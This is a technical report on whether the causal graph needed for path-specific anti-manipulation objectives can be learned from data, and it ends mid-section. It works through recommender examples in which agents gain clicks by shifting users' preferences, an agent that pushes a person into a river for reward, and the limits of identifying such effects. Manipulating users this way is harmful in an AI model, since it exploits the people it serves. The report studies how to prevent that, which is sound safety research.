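# Can the Causal Graph Behind Path-Specific Anti-Manipulation Objectives Be Learned?

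## Causal graphs, interventions and what data can identify

A causal model describes mathematically which things in a system affect which others. Researchers in fields from epidemiology to economics use such models to work out the effects of an action, which often differ from what tends to happen alongside it. AI safety researchers have applied them to a narrower problem. A system rewarded for a person's behaviour, such as clicks or ratings, can sometimes earn more reward by changing the person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes the path-specific objective, which gives a system no credit for reward that it obtains by changing a person's preferences. To compute it, a designer needs a causal graph in which the person's preferences are a separate variable.

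Can data determine that variable, the arrows connecting it to the other variables, and the size of the effect that runs through it? Or does whoever draws the graph make an untestable decision about which changes in a person are changes in her values and which are changes in her beliefs?

### A recommender that can change its users

The running example is a recommender, software that chooses posts for a user and learns from her clicks what to show next. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) represents it as a causal chain in which posts influence the user's opinions, opinions influence clicks, and clicks are the reward. The paper suggests that more emotional users may be easier to predict, in which case making users emotional would raise the click rate.

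Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated something similar in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their artificial users' tastes drifted with what they saw, and the users behaved less randomly once their tastes reached certain regions, so a recommender could gain engagement by steering them there. A recommender that optimised for the long run got 7.49 units of engagement, against 5.71 for one that looked only one step ahead. Scored by users' initial tastes, however, the long-run recommender got −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. The researchers designed the environment to reward manipulation, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much of it happens in practice.

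A smaller version with invented numbers is enough to explain the tools. Half of a platform's users are already interested in politics (T = 1) and half are not (T = 0). For a week, each user gets either a political feed (A = 1) or a mixed one (A = 0). By the end of the week, the user has some taste for political posts (W), and at the weekend she either clicks on a political post (C = 1) or ignores it (C = 0).

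### Graphs and structural equations

A causal graph is a set of variables with arrows between some of them. The arrow from A to W means that the feed is a direct cause of taste, so changing the feed while holding the other variables fixed can change taste. The graphs here are acyclic, meaning that no path along the arrows leads from a variable back to itself. In the running example, the arrows go from T to A (because the recommender has learned who likes politics), from T to W, from A to W, and from W to C.

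The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) notes that whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the modeller has included. This matters more than usual here. If W is removed from the graph, arrows run straight from T and A to C. Both graphs are correct and make the same predictions about every click, so the clicks alone give no reason to include a taste variable.

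Structural equations fill in the arrows. Each variable gets one equation, which contains its direct causes and, where needed, a background term for everything that the graph omits:

- A = 1 with probability 0.9 if T = 1, and with probability 0.1 if T = 0
- W = 0.1 + 0.4T + 0.2A
- C = 1 if U is less than W, where U is a random number between 0 and 1

So a user without prior interest clicks with probability 0.1 after the mixed feed and 0.3 after the political one. For a user with prior interest, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.7. The graph contains less information than the equations, because the arrow from A to W would look the same if the 0.2 were 0.02.

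### Observing, setting and looking back

Suppose an analyst has only the platform's logs of feeds and clicks. In the logs, 66% of users who got the political feed clicked, compared with 14% of those who got the mixed feed. Most of this gap of 52 percentage points is not an effect of the feed, since nine in ten users who got the political feed already liked politics.

To find out what the feed does, someone has to intervene on it. An intervention sets a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other equation unchanged, such as flipping a coin to choose each user's feed. In the model, the analyst replaces the equation for A with a constant and removes the arrow from T to A, which is written do(A = 1) when the constant is 1. Half of all users click under do(A = 1) and 30% click under do(A = 0), so the effect of the feed is 20 percentage points.

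The other 32 points are confounding from the imbalance in prior interest between the groups. When a confounder shifts the outcome by the same amount under either treatment, as it does here, the gap in the logs equals the true effect plus the confounder's weight times its imbalance between the groups (Jung, Seo and colleagues, 2026, *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*). Here that is 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.52.

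A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) distinguishes counterfactual questions, which are about the past, from questions about interventions, which are usually about the future. Suppose a woman with no prior interest in politics got the political feed and clicked. Would she have clicked after the mixed feed? Because she clicked, we know that her U was below 0.3. With the mixed feed, her W would have been 0.1, so she would have clicked only if her U was below 0.1. Since her U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.3, the probability that she would have clicked is one in three.

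That answer depends on the equations much more than the 20-point effect did. If we replace the single background term U with two independent ones, one for the mixed feed and one for the political feed, every click rate stays the same, with or without a coin flip. But the woman's click then carries no information about what she would have done after the mixed feed, and the chance that she would have clicked drops to one in ten. No experiment on feeds can distinguish the two versions, because nobody can give the same woman both feeds in the same week.

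Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of this framework, arranges the three sorts of question in a hierarchy, from association to intervention to counterfactuals. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) states that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two sorts. The reverse is not true, as the woman's case illustrates. According to *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025), each step up requires strictly stronger assumptions or data, and counterfactuals require a fully specified model. The path-specific objective is a counterfactual because it pairs the action taken with the preferences that some other action would have produced.

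### Variables that nobody measures

A platform records feeds and clicks, but not taste (W). Taste is a latent variable, so nobody measures it directly and its value must be inferred from its effects.

Inferring a user's preferences from her choices requires a choice model, a formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item on offer. Carroll and colleagues assumed one in which this probability grows exponentially with how well the item fits her preferences. With real people, they could not check the inferred preferences against true ones because, as they put it, "there is no ground truth for human preferences". This was partly why they simulated users.

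Beliefs are latent too. A platform could ask a user how likely she thinks a close election is, but her reply is itself behaviour, which depends on her beliefs, how she reads the question, and perhaps what she wants the asker to think. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) groups preferences, opinions and beliefs as the "underlying latent states" that a recommender indirectly interacts with. These states also affect one another. Carroll and colleagues gave their artificial users beliefs about which posts would come next, and those beliefs helped shape the users' later preferences. They expected real users' beliefs about the wider world to play the same role.

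According to *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024), modellers either take the hidden dynamics from existing work on opinion dynamics or psychology, or learn them from data. What they can learn from data depends on whether the dynamics are identifiable.

### Identifiability

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a stated kind, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Assuming unlimited data removes sampling error. Two models are observationally equivalent if they predict the same data of that kind. If equivalent models give different values for a quantity, it is not identifiable, and its identified set is all the values compatible with the data and assumptions.

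In the simplest example, X is a user's exposure to political posts and Y is her interest in politics. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. In one model, posts create interest, so Y = 0.5X + noise. In the other, interest attracts posts, so X = 0.5Y + noise. If the noise has variance 0.75 in each, the two models imply the same joint distribution of X and Y, so no amount of logged data can distinguish them. But if someone sets exposure to 2, average interest rises to 1 in the first model and stays at 0 in the second.

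If those are the only candidates, the identified set for the effect of a unit of exposure is {0, 0.5}. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (Cooper and Velasquez, 2026) adds another possibility, an unobserved common cause of X and Y. If this common cause can have any strength and the graph also has an arrow from X to Y, the identified set is all real numbers.

Cooper and Velasquez write that only interventions can tell such structures apart. That holds if we assume nothing about the form of the equations, but the Stanford Encyclopedia lists exceptions. For example, if the equations are linear, the noise terms are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed, observation alone reveals which variable causes which. So whether researchers can determine the direction of causation from the same logs depends on what they are willing to assume about noise.

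Identifiability also depends on which variables the researcher observes. Jung and colleagues built a benchmark that keeps the causal world and the target effect fixed and varies only which variables are available. An analyst could recover the same effect from a record of the confounder, a variable that carries the whole effect, a randomised nudge that acts only through the treatment, or noisy stand-ins for the confounder. Each route needs its own assumptions. In the running case, logs of feeds and clicks alone do not identify the effect of the feed. Adding a column for prior interest makes the effect identifiable if the analyst also assumes that nothing else drives both feed and clicks. The difference in click rates is then 0.7 − 0.5 among users with a prior interest and 0.3 − 0.1 among those without, which is 20 percentage points in both groups.

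Even a perfect experiment cannot determine some quantities. One is the share of users the political feed turned into clickers, meaning people who click after it but would not have clicked after the mixed feed. In the coin-flip experiment, 50% of users click after the political feed and 30% after the mixed feed. The share is 20% if the political feed put nobody off, and could be as high as 50% if it put off everyone who would have clicked after the mixed feed. This range is the identified set. Recording prior interest narrows it to between 20% and 40%, but adding ten million users would not narrow it. The share is 20% in the version of the model with one background term and 31% in the version with two.

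Econometricians distinguish such failures by how general they are. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) calls two parameter values observationally equivalent if the observed distribution fits both, and potentially observationally equivalent if some possible distribution would fit both. The difference matters because some data can determine a value that other data leave open. If every user had clicked after the political feed and none after the mixed one, the same reasoning would have put the share at exactly 100%.

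### Three kinds of data

Observation means logs that nobody has interfered with: what the recommender chose for its own reasons, and what users did next.

If a recommender sometimes picks a feed at random, the resulting data identify the effect of the feed on anything the platform records, such as clicks. Without further assumptions, they do not identify the effect on W, which the platform does not record.

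A direct intervention on a person's state would set W, or a belief, without directly changing anything else about her. If an experimenter could fix W at 0.3 for everybody, 30% of users should click, regardless of which feed they had seen. Any difference in click rates between the feeds would mean that the political feed also affects clicks by a route that bypasses taste. But experimenters cannot randomize a person's tastes. Telling a user something sets what she hears, which may change her beliefs, mood and trust in the platform all at once.

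Researchers can use the last two kinds of data to answer questions at Pearl's level of intervention, but each kind covers different variables. No data belong to the counterfactual level, because nobody observes what a person would have done instead. Simulations such as Carroll and colleagues' provide none of the three kinds of data about real people, because the researchers chose the equations that determine how the simulated users behave.

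### Belief, value and preference

Papers in this area use different names for the same part of the graph. Carey and colleagues call it the user's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues call it delicate state, the part of the world that is easy to manipulate and for which a reward is hard to specify, and their examples include political beliefs and user preferences. Carroll and colleagues call it preferences, which they model as a list of numbers that assigns a score to every possible item.

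In this report, a belief is what a person takes to be true or likely. A value is what she wants for its own sake, whatever she believes about the facts. A preference is a ranking of options that depends on both her beliefs and her values. The preference node is the variable in the graph that represents her preferences and that the designer has marked as delicate state.

Suppose a user is choosing between a cooking clip and a clip about the local election. The cooking clip is worth 3 to her. The election clip is worth 10 if the race is close and nothing otherwise, and she thinks the chance of a close race is 20%, so its expected value is 2 and she picks the cooking clip. After a week of political posts, she picks the election clip. She may now think the chance of a close race is 40%, or she may still think it is 20% but care twice as much about close races, so that the clip is worth 20 if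 the race is close. Either change raises the clip's expected value to 4, so we cannot tell from her click whether her belief or her values changed.

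## The path-specific objective and what it presupposes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt built their objective on a graphical test for whether an agent gains by influencing a given variable. The test requires a causal graph that includes the agent.

### Influence diagrams and incentives

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of variable. Decision nodes are the agent's choices, utility nodes are its rewards, and structure nodes are everything else. An arrow from a variable into a decision node means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. Every variable except the decisions has a structural equation. The agent makes its decisions using a policy, a rule that picks an action given what it has observed. An optimal policy has the highest expected reward.

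So far in the running example, the feed has affected clicks only through the user's taste. Now suppose it also determines which post the recommender offers her at the weekend. After a week of the political feed (A = 1), the recommender offers a political post, which she clicks with probability W. After a week of the mixed feed (A = 0), it offers a cooking post, which anyone clicks with probability 0.2. Taste still follows W = 0.1 + 0.4T + 0.2A, and the reward R is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The feed now affects the reward directly, through the post offered, and indirectly, through taste.

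For a user with no prior interest in politics, the political feed earns 0.3 on average and the mixed feed 0.2, so a recommender that maximises clicks picks the political feed. It does so only because that feed will change her taste. If her taste had stayed at 0.1, the cooking post would have been the better choice.

W(a) is the taste that feed a would produce, and R(a, W(a′)) is the reward when the user gets feed a but has the taste that feed a′ would have produced. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses mixed quantities like this one to define the instrumental control incentive. An agent has this incentive on a variable if, under every optimal policy, changing that variable alone to the value some other action would have given it would change the agent's expected reward. For the user above, the optimal action is the political feed, R(1, W(1)) averages 0.3, and R(1, W(0)) averages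 0.1. These averages differ, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on her taste.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a plainer version with two conditions: the agent must be able to cause an event, and the event must raise the agent's reward. Prior interest (T) meets only the second. The recommender would get more reward if more of its users had started out interested in politics, but no arrow runs from the feed to T, so the recommender cannot influence it.

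Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path leads from the decision through X to the reward. The proof that such a path is necessary is short. If no path leads from the decision to X, the agent's action doesn't affect X. If no path leads from X to the reward, X doesn't affect the reward. In either case, replacing X with the value it would take under another action leaves the reward unchanged, so the two expectations are equal.

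For the other half, Carey and colleagues take any path from the decision through X to the reward, let each variable on it copy the one before, and set all other variables to 0. The agent then gets a reward of 1 by choosing 1, but would get 0 if X took the value it has when the agent chooses 0. So whenever the graph contains such a path, some set of equations that fits the graph creates the incentive.

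The test can therefore rule out an incentive from the graph alone when the path is missing, but a path that is present shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. The definition also ignores side effects. If every optimal policy changes X but X does not affect the reward, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on X, however large the change.

### Delicate state and stability

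The obvious remedy for a bad incentive is a better reward function. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that one is available here: "Imagine the unenviable task of writing down which user-preferences are desirable!" They call a part of the world subtle if it is hard to specify a reward for it, and they give five reasons why it might be:

- There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or it may be wrong to write one down, as with political views.
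- A ranking may exist, but we may not trust the designers to describe it.
- The designers may be unable to enforce the reward, for instance if the agent can alter the hardware that computes it.
- The law may forbid the reward, as when the variable is a market price and deliberately moving it would count as market manipulation.
- The designers may want a division of labour, like the one that has judges apply the law without regard to political consequences.

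Leaving such a variable out of the reward does not remove the incentive to change it. The recommender is rewarded for clicks, not for changing users' taste, but changing their taste still increases its reward.

A part of the world is manipulable if deliberate action on it can easily cause harm, and delicate state is both subtle and manipulable. Removing an agent's incentive to control delicate state makes the agent safe only if that state is also stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to cause harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare state that is both delicate and stable to a puzzle box, which comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives fumbling and even use as a mallet.

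They hypothesise, without data, that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people think for themselves even though many influences pull them in different directions. They also point out that one example can show that a system is unstable, while stability is hard to prove. Anything manipulable is unstable under at least some behaviour, so the practical question is how much harm a particular agent does when it is not trying to influence the state. Only observing that agent could answer this.

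### Withholding credit

The formal setting is a process that runs in steps. At each step, the state of the world has a robust part, S, which the designers are content to let the agent influence, and a delicate part, Z. The reward and the next step's S and Z can all depend on the current S, the current Z and the agent's action.

To score an action a, the designer also chooses a default action ā, the reference action for the delicate state. The path-specific objective is the expected reward when the agent takes a but Z develops as it would have under ā:

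score of a = E[R(a, Z(ā))]

The robust state responds to the real action and, at each step, to the substituted Z. Strictly, the path-specific effect is the difference between this quantity and the expected reward when the agent takes ā itself. That second term is the same for every candidate action, so dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged. When the agent has many decisions to make, the designer scores them one at a time and fills in the later ones with the policy the agent currently expects to follow.

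In graph terms, the substitution deletes every arrow into Z from an action or the robust state S, starting at the present step. The arrows from S must also be deleted because an action can affect Z through S. For example, a gripping feed might keep a user on the platform longer, and the extra hours might change her taste. No path then leads from the action to Z, so by the theorem the agent can have no instrumental control incentive on Z. An agent trained on this score behaves optimally for the cut graph, so we should look for its incentives in that graph.

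The arrows out of Z stay, so the agent still takes the user's preferences into account. With the mixed feed as the default action, the running example gives these figures:

| User | Feed | Expected clicks | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prior interest | Political | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| No prior interest | Mixed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Prior interest | Political | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Prior interest | Mixed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

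Under the path-specific objective, the recommender switches the first user to the mixed feed because it gets no credit for the interest in politics that the political feed would have created. It keeps showing political posts to the second user, who liked them anyway.

But the political feed also raises the second user's taste from 0.5 to 0.7. The objective removes credit for the extra clicks but doesn't penalize this influence. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained this way may still affect Z systematically as a side effect of pursuing something else.

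They chose this deliberately. A recommender penalized heavily enough for every shift in taste would give the second user cooking posts, and it would also gain by preventing shifts it did not cause. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish having no incentive to change people's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer no incentive because they do not want to block changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

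The link between incentives and intention supports the same choice. Farquhar and colleagues say their agent does not intend to affect the delicate state, where an agent intends the effects that serve its goal. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), which formally defines intention, the graphical criteria for intending an outcome are the same as those for an instrumental control incentive. On this definition, an agent with no path through Z to its reward cannot be changing Z on purpose. Whether that is enough depends on how stable Z is, since unintended influence can do as much damage as intended influence.

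### The agent and the ice cream

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with an agent that is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It has three actions:

- The long way always works and earns 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives.
- The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and while she is there the action does nothing.
- Barging pushes her into the river and earns 0, after which the short way is open.

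An ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. In a case this simple, the designers could fix the reward by hand. A penalty of 11 for barging would lower that plan's total to −1 and make the long way the better choice.

For the path-specific objective, the delicate state is the person's position, which the designers hold at "on the path". Barging and then taking the short way now scores 0, because barging itself earns nothing and the calculation still has the person blocking the short way. The long way scores 1, so the agent takes it, and the designers don't have to decide how bad it is to push someone into a river.

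Under these payoffs, barging first and then going the long way also totals 1. The objective therefore gives the agent no reason either to barge or to avoid barging, and the agent prefers to go straight to the long way only if delay lowers its payoff. A penalty for delay is easy to add in the example. But if harming the delicate state were convenient for some other purpose, the agent would have a reason to do it.

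The researchers then made the agent clumsy, with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes pushes the person into the river by accident. Once she is there, the objective holds her position at "in the river", and the agent takes the short way and collects 10. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for the accidents. The researchers consider this flexibility a merit, because an agent that avoided the short way even after an accident would incur the same penalties and collect less. But the agent also benefits from changes to the delicate state once they have happened, including changes it caused.

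### Three ways to fill in the preferences

Somebody has to supply the value of Z under the default action, and Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways of doing it.

| Method | What replaces the real preferences | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | Preferences as they would have developed under a trusted reference policy | How the whole system, user included, responds to that policy |
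| State baseline | Preferences as a fixed rule says they develop | How preferences tend to change by themselves |
| Fixed state | Preferences as they were at some starting point | What they were then, and that they change little |

The researchers consider the policy baseline the most principled of the three and treat the other two as heuristics for designers who cannot simulate the whole system. If the designer fills in the preferences that the agent's own behaviour produces, the result is the ordinary objective, which still gives the agent an incentive to manipulate those preferences.

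In all three methods, the value the designer fills in must not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. Suppose a state baseline predicts next month's taste from the hours a user spent on the platform this month. If the feed affects those hours, it also affects the filled-in taste, and the agent once again gains by changing that value.

"Some starting point" in the last row could mean the initial state or the state at the moment of decision. The paper's text mentions the first, while its formula uses the second. In the ice-cream example, if the designers had fixed the person's position at the beginning, the clumsy agent would never have taken the short way, even with her already in the river. For a recommender, using the current state makes each shift in a user's taste part of the reference for the next decision, while using the initial state means evaluating her clicks for years by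 the tastes she had when she signed up.

Everitt and colleagues made an earlier proposal that amounts to the fixed-state method. It rewards a recommender for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of for real clicks. The recommender then gains nothing by changing the user, because the model stays the same. They add that the model must predict what the original user would have clicked, without the effect of earlier posts, and suggest training it on posts offered one at a time.

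The default matters as much as the method. In the running example, if the default is the political feed, the taste filled in for the user without prior interest is 0.3. The political feed then scores 0.3 and the mixed feed 0.2, so the recommender goes back to showing her politics. Farquhar and colleagues advise taking the default from a policy the designers trust. Designers cannot learn from user data which policy deserves that trust, because a reference policy is not an estimate of anything.

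### The recommender experiment

For a larger test, Farquhar and colleagues reused a simulated recommender from Krueger and colleagues. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each type of user has a level of loyalty, which determines how often those users appear, and a level of interest in each type of article, which determines how likely they are to click. A click raises the user's loyalty. Showing a user an article raises their interest in that type, whether or not they click.

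A population of small neural networks made the recommendations, and each learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the training procedure copied the best-scoring networks over the worst. This copying creates the unwanted incentive. A network trained only to predict the next click gains nothing from changing its users, but a network whose past recommendations happen to have made its users more predictable scores well and gets copied. Krueger and colleagues had found that adding the copying step made users' interests drift faster and further, although only among networks that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

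Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may win loyal users by being good but should not try to change what they like. They then changed the score that decides which networks get copied, so that it measured how a network would have done with substituted interests. The fixed-state version used the users' initial interests. The policy baseline used the interests users would have developed if they had received random articles. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite type of article grew slightly at every step. They trained for 2,000 steps and repeated the training with 100 random seeds.

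All three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more. The networks were about as accurate as before, loyalty changed as much as before, and each version added less than 15% to training time.

The researchers also tried context swapping, a remedy from Krueger and colleagues that moves the networks between copies of the simulated world so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. At first it slowed learning, which also slowed the drift in interests. Later it made the networks more accurate, and interests ended up drifting more.

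Users' interests drifted under every method. Even a recommender that chose articles at random caused drift, because people in this simulator always come to like what they see. A recommender that predicts well shows the same topic more often, so it causes more drift than a random one, whether or not it has an incentive to. The simulated users are unstable in the sense defined above, and the experiment shows that removing the incentive does not make an agent safe when users are unstable.

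The hundred seeds rule out luck within this one simulator, but they don't show that the result would hold for real users. Krueger and colleagues did not aim to reproduce real users, and they call their environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". The simulator also gave them information that a platform would lack. Interests were stored in a separate table that they could read at any time. They knew which variables affected interests because the equations were in the code, and they could work out what would have happened to the same users under random recommendations. The experiment is a good test of whether the objective does what the theorem guarantees when a designer knows all this, but it doesn't test whether a designer could learn it.

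### What the designer has to know

To compute the score E[R(a, Z(ā))] for real people, a designer needs four pieces of knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues list four implementation difficulties at the end of their paper: graph discovery, causal estimation, distribution observation and moral choices. The two lists overlap but do not match one to one.

The designer first has to know which variables exist. The formula treats Z as a separate variable, so Z must correspond to something separate in the world. In the first version of the running example, a graph without a taste variable could predict every click as well as a graph with one. Identifying the variables is part of graph discovery, which the researchers call difficult in real settings because it is unclear "how to carve up reality".

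A poor division of the user's state into Z and S can defeat the objective even if every arrow in the graph is right. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as a proxy for it. Suppose a designer puts the user's taste into Z and leaves her mood in S. If political posts make her angry, and angry users click more, the recommender has an incentive to make her angry, and it may choose much the same posts as it would have without the path-specific objective.

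Graph discovery also covers the arrows. The designer needs to know all the routes by which an action can reach the preference node, to cut them, and all the routes by which preferences affect the reward, to keep them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their incentive analysis requires known causal relationships, but they add that these often follow from the design of the agent and its objective, which eases the requirement somewhat. That is true of the arrow from clicks to reward, which the platform's engineers put there, but not of the arrows into and out of a user's preferences, which nobody designed.

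The counterfactual effect comes next, and the researchers list it as causal estimation. In the table of scores above, the political feed scores 0.1 for the user with no prior interest. This is the click rate of someone who is offered a political post but has the taste that the mixed feed would have given her. The platform's logs contain no such person, because every user who was offered the political post had spent the week on the political feed. The 0.1 came from the example's equations, which are known because the example is invented. Farquhar and colleagues note that even experiments cannot identify this quantity for effects over more than one time step, so they rely on simulation or further assumptions.

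Their third difficulty, distribution observation, affects all of this work. The fixed-state method requires the user's preferences at the start, the state baseline requires them at each decision, and estimating the equations requires them throughout. The researchers say that the designer must observe the state at least in part, and that this can be hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

Lastly, the designer has to know which variable is the preference node. The formula works equally well with any variable in the place of Z, so it cannot identify the right one. The researchers call deciding what is delicate "a complicated ethical decision". In their own experiment, they could have marked loyalty as delicate too, which would have changed the objective but not the simulator or its data.

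The designer must also decide which parts of a user's preferences to mark, because preferences depend on both beliefs and values. Take the user who switched from the cooking clip to the election clip. If the designer marks her preferences as a whole, the recommender gets no credit for the click, even if all it did was show her accurate information that the race was close. If the designer marks only her values, the recommender gets full credit for the click, whether that information was true or false.

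## Whether the effect can be computed when the graph is known

Suppose the designer has the right causal graph, with preferences as a separate variable. She can measure each user's preferences without error and run any experiment, including one that sets preferences directly. Can she then compute the path-specific score, E[R(a, Z(ā))], from her data?

Statisticians have studied this question for decades in mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a treatment among the routes by which it reaches an outcome. Here the treatment is the feed, the outcome is the reward, and preferences are the mediator, a variable on one of the routes. Over a single step, the designer can compute the score from experiments only by adding an assumption that no experiment can check. Over two or more steps, even that assumption is not enough if the robust state influences preferences.

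### A variable that needs two values

In *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, Steen and Vansteelandt (2018) use a trial of job-search training as their example. Researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and gave another 552 a booklet of tips. The workshops might relieve depression by helping people find jobs. They might also build confidence, which helps people find jobs and also improves their mood directly.

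To work out how much of the benefit comes through jobs, an analyst has to imagine a person who attends the workshops but has the employment status that the booklet would have given her. Her confidence then needs two values, because its direct effect on her mood should be based on the confidence she gained from the workshops, while its effect on her chances of a job should be based on the confidence she would have had with only the booklet.

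To apply the criterion of Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), the analyst first chooses the paths along which to count the treatment's effect. A variable that the treatment affects directly is a "recanting witness" if one path from the treatment through it to the outcome is among the chosen paths and another is not. The name compares the variable to a witness who gives one statement and then retracts it. As Steen and Vansteelandt report the theorem, in a graph with no hidden variables and independent background terms, the path-specific effect is identifiable if and only if there is no recanting witness.

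Farquhar and colleagues cite this theorem but reverse a negation, writing that the effect is unidentifiable when there is *no* such variable. Their example and conclusion both fit the correct version.

Their example is S₁, the robust state one step after the action. Suppose the recommender chooses this week's feed, and S₁ is how heavily the user is using the platform by the end of the week. Z₂ is her preferences the week after, and R₂ is her clicks in that later week. S₁ affects R₂ along two paths:

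- **Feed → S₁ → R₂.** Heavy users see more posts, so they click more. The objective counts this path, because the designer is content for the recommender to win regular users.
- **Feed → S₁ → Z₂ → R₂.** Heavy users also come to like what the platform shows them. The objective excludes this path.

So S₁ must take its actual value on the path to the reward and its default value on the path to preferences. If we leave out the feed's direct effects on preferences and clicks to keep the formula short, the score is:

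score of a = E[R₂(S₁(a), Z₂(S₁(ā)))]

In an invented example of the difficulty, 60% of users become heavy users after a gripping feed, and 30% do after the default feed. Heavy use gives users a taste for political posts by the following week, and light use does not. In that week, a heavy user with the taste always clicks, a heavy user without it clicks with probability 0.2, and a light user never clicks. The click rate under the default feed is therefore 0.3.

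The gripping feed's score depends on how many users would be heavy users whichever feed they saw. If the gripping feed puts nobody off, this group is the whole 30% who would use the default feed heavily, and the score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36. If it puts all of them off, the group is empty, and the score is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. So the gripping feed may score better or worse than the default. An experimenter could set use and taste by hand, confirm every figure in the example, and still not know which feed scores better, because she never sees the same user in the same week after both feeds.

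Assuming independent background terms does not help here. That assumption limits how the causes of one variable can relate to the causes of another, but S₁(a) and S₁(ā) are two values of the same variable for the same person. The designer could assume that the gripping feed puts nobody off, which would fix the score at 0.36. But the two percentages cannot confirm this assumption, because it is about individuals.

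The problem can remain even if heavy use has no direct effect on taste. If the recommender bases a user's next feed on how heavily she used the platform, S₁ still affects her preferences through that feed.

### The assumption behind the one-step case

Farquhar and colleagues make an exception for effects over one time step, where the action affects preferences and the reward, preferences affect the reward, and no variable has to take two values. But the theorem still requires independent background terms, and whether the effect can be computed here depends entirely on whether they are independent.

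In this setting the requirement implies a cross-world assumption: how a user would respond to the new action in each preference state is independent of the state that the default action would have put her in. If the reward is 1 when a user engages and 0 otherwise, the derivation takes three steps, which Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2021) set out in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*:

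1. Sort users by their default state. The score is the sum, over the states z, of the probability that R(a, z) = 1 and Z(ā) = z.
2. By the cross-world assumption, replace each of these joint probabilities with a product, P(R(a, z) = 1) × P(Z(ā) = z).
3. If nothing confounds the variables within either group, replace each factor with a frequency from the data, P(R = 1 | a, z) × P(Z = z | ā).

The result is called the mediation formula. Only the second step combines what happens under two different actions. Farquhar and colleagues define their causal models with mutually independent background terms, so their framework includes the cross-world assumption.

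Suppose the default action puts half of all users in preference state 1 and half in state 0. Under the new action, half of users would engage if everyone were in state 1, and half would engage if everyone were in state 0. The mediation formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Without the cross-world assumption, the score could be anything from 0 to 1.

To see how, suppose that half of the users are readers, whom the default action would put in state 1, and half are skimmers, whom it would put in state 0. The new action puts every user in a state at random, whatever her type. There are two ways in which the types might respond to it:

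| Type of user | State after the default action | Matched case: engages with the new action | Mismatched case: engages with the new action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 1 | Only in state 1 | Only in state 0 |
| Skimmers | 0 | Only in state 0 | Only in state 1 |
| Path-specific score | | 1 | 0 |

In the matched case, every user would engage if she had the preferences that the default action would have given her, while in the mismatched case, no user would. But in both cases, if an experimenter gives everyone the new action and sets everyone's state to the same value, half of them engage, whether that value is 0 or 1. If some users follow the matched pattern and the rest the mismatched one, the score equals the share who follow the matched pattern, so it can take any value between 0 and 1.

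Suppose the default action scores 0.4 with readers and skimmers alike. A designer who uses the mediation formula will then prefer the new action, whose value under the formula is 0.5. In the mismatched case, everyone who engages with the new action does so because it moved them out of their default state. A survey of the whole population would not reveal this, because half of all users are in each state after either action.

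Robins and colleagues give sharp bounds for the binary case, meaning bounds that no one can narrow without further data or assumptions. For each state, let p be the share of users the default action puts in that state and e the share who engage with the new action when in that state. The score is at least the sum of max(0, p + e − 1) over the two states and at most the sum of min(p, e).

The bounds are narrower when the default action puts most users in the same state. If it puts 90% of users in state 1, and 90% of all users would engage in that state and 10% in the other, the score must be between 0.8 and 1. If it puts everyone in state 1, the bounds are equal and the designer doesn't need the cross-world assumption.

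The fixed-state method avoids the assumption in a similar way when it uses the preferences a user has at the moment of decision. The designer can record those preferences before the recommender acts, so she doesn't need a second world to obtain them. She then needs the result of an experiment that gives the user the new feed while holding the user's preferences fixed. That experiment would be hard to run, but it involves only one world. Its result equals the score relative to the default action only if the default would have left the user's preferences unchanged.

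### Why no experiment can check it

To observe R(a, Z(ā)) directly, an experimenter would have to give someone the default action, record her preferences, and then give her the new action while holding her preferences at the recorded value. Robins and colleagues point out that this works only in the rare cases where a valid crossover trial is possible, meaning that the first treatment does not affect a person's response to the second.

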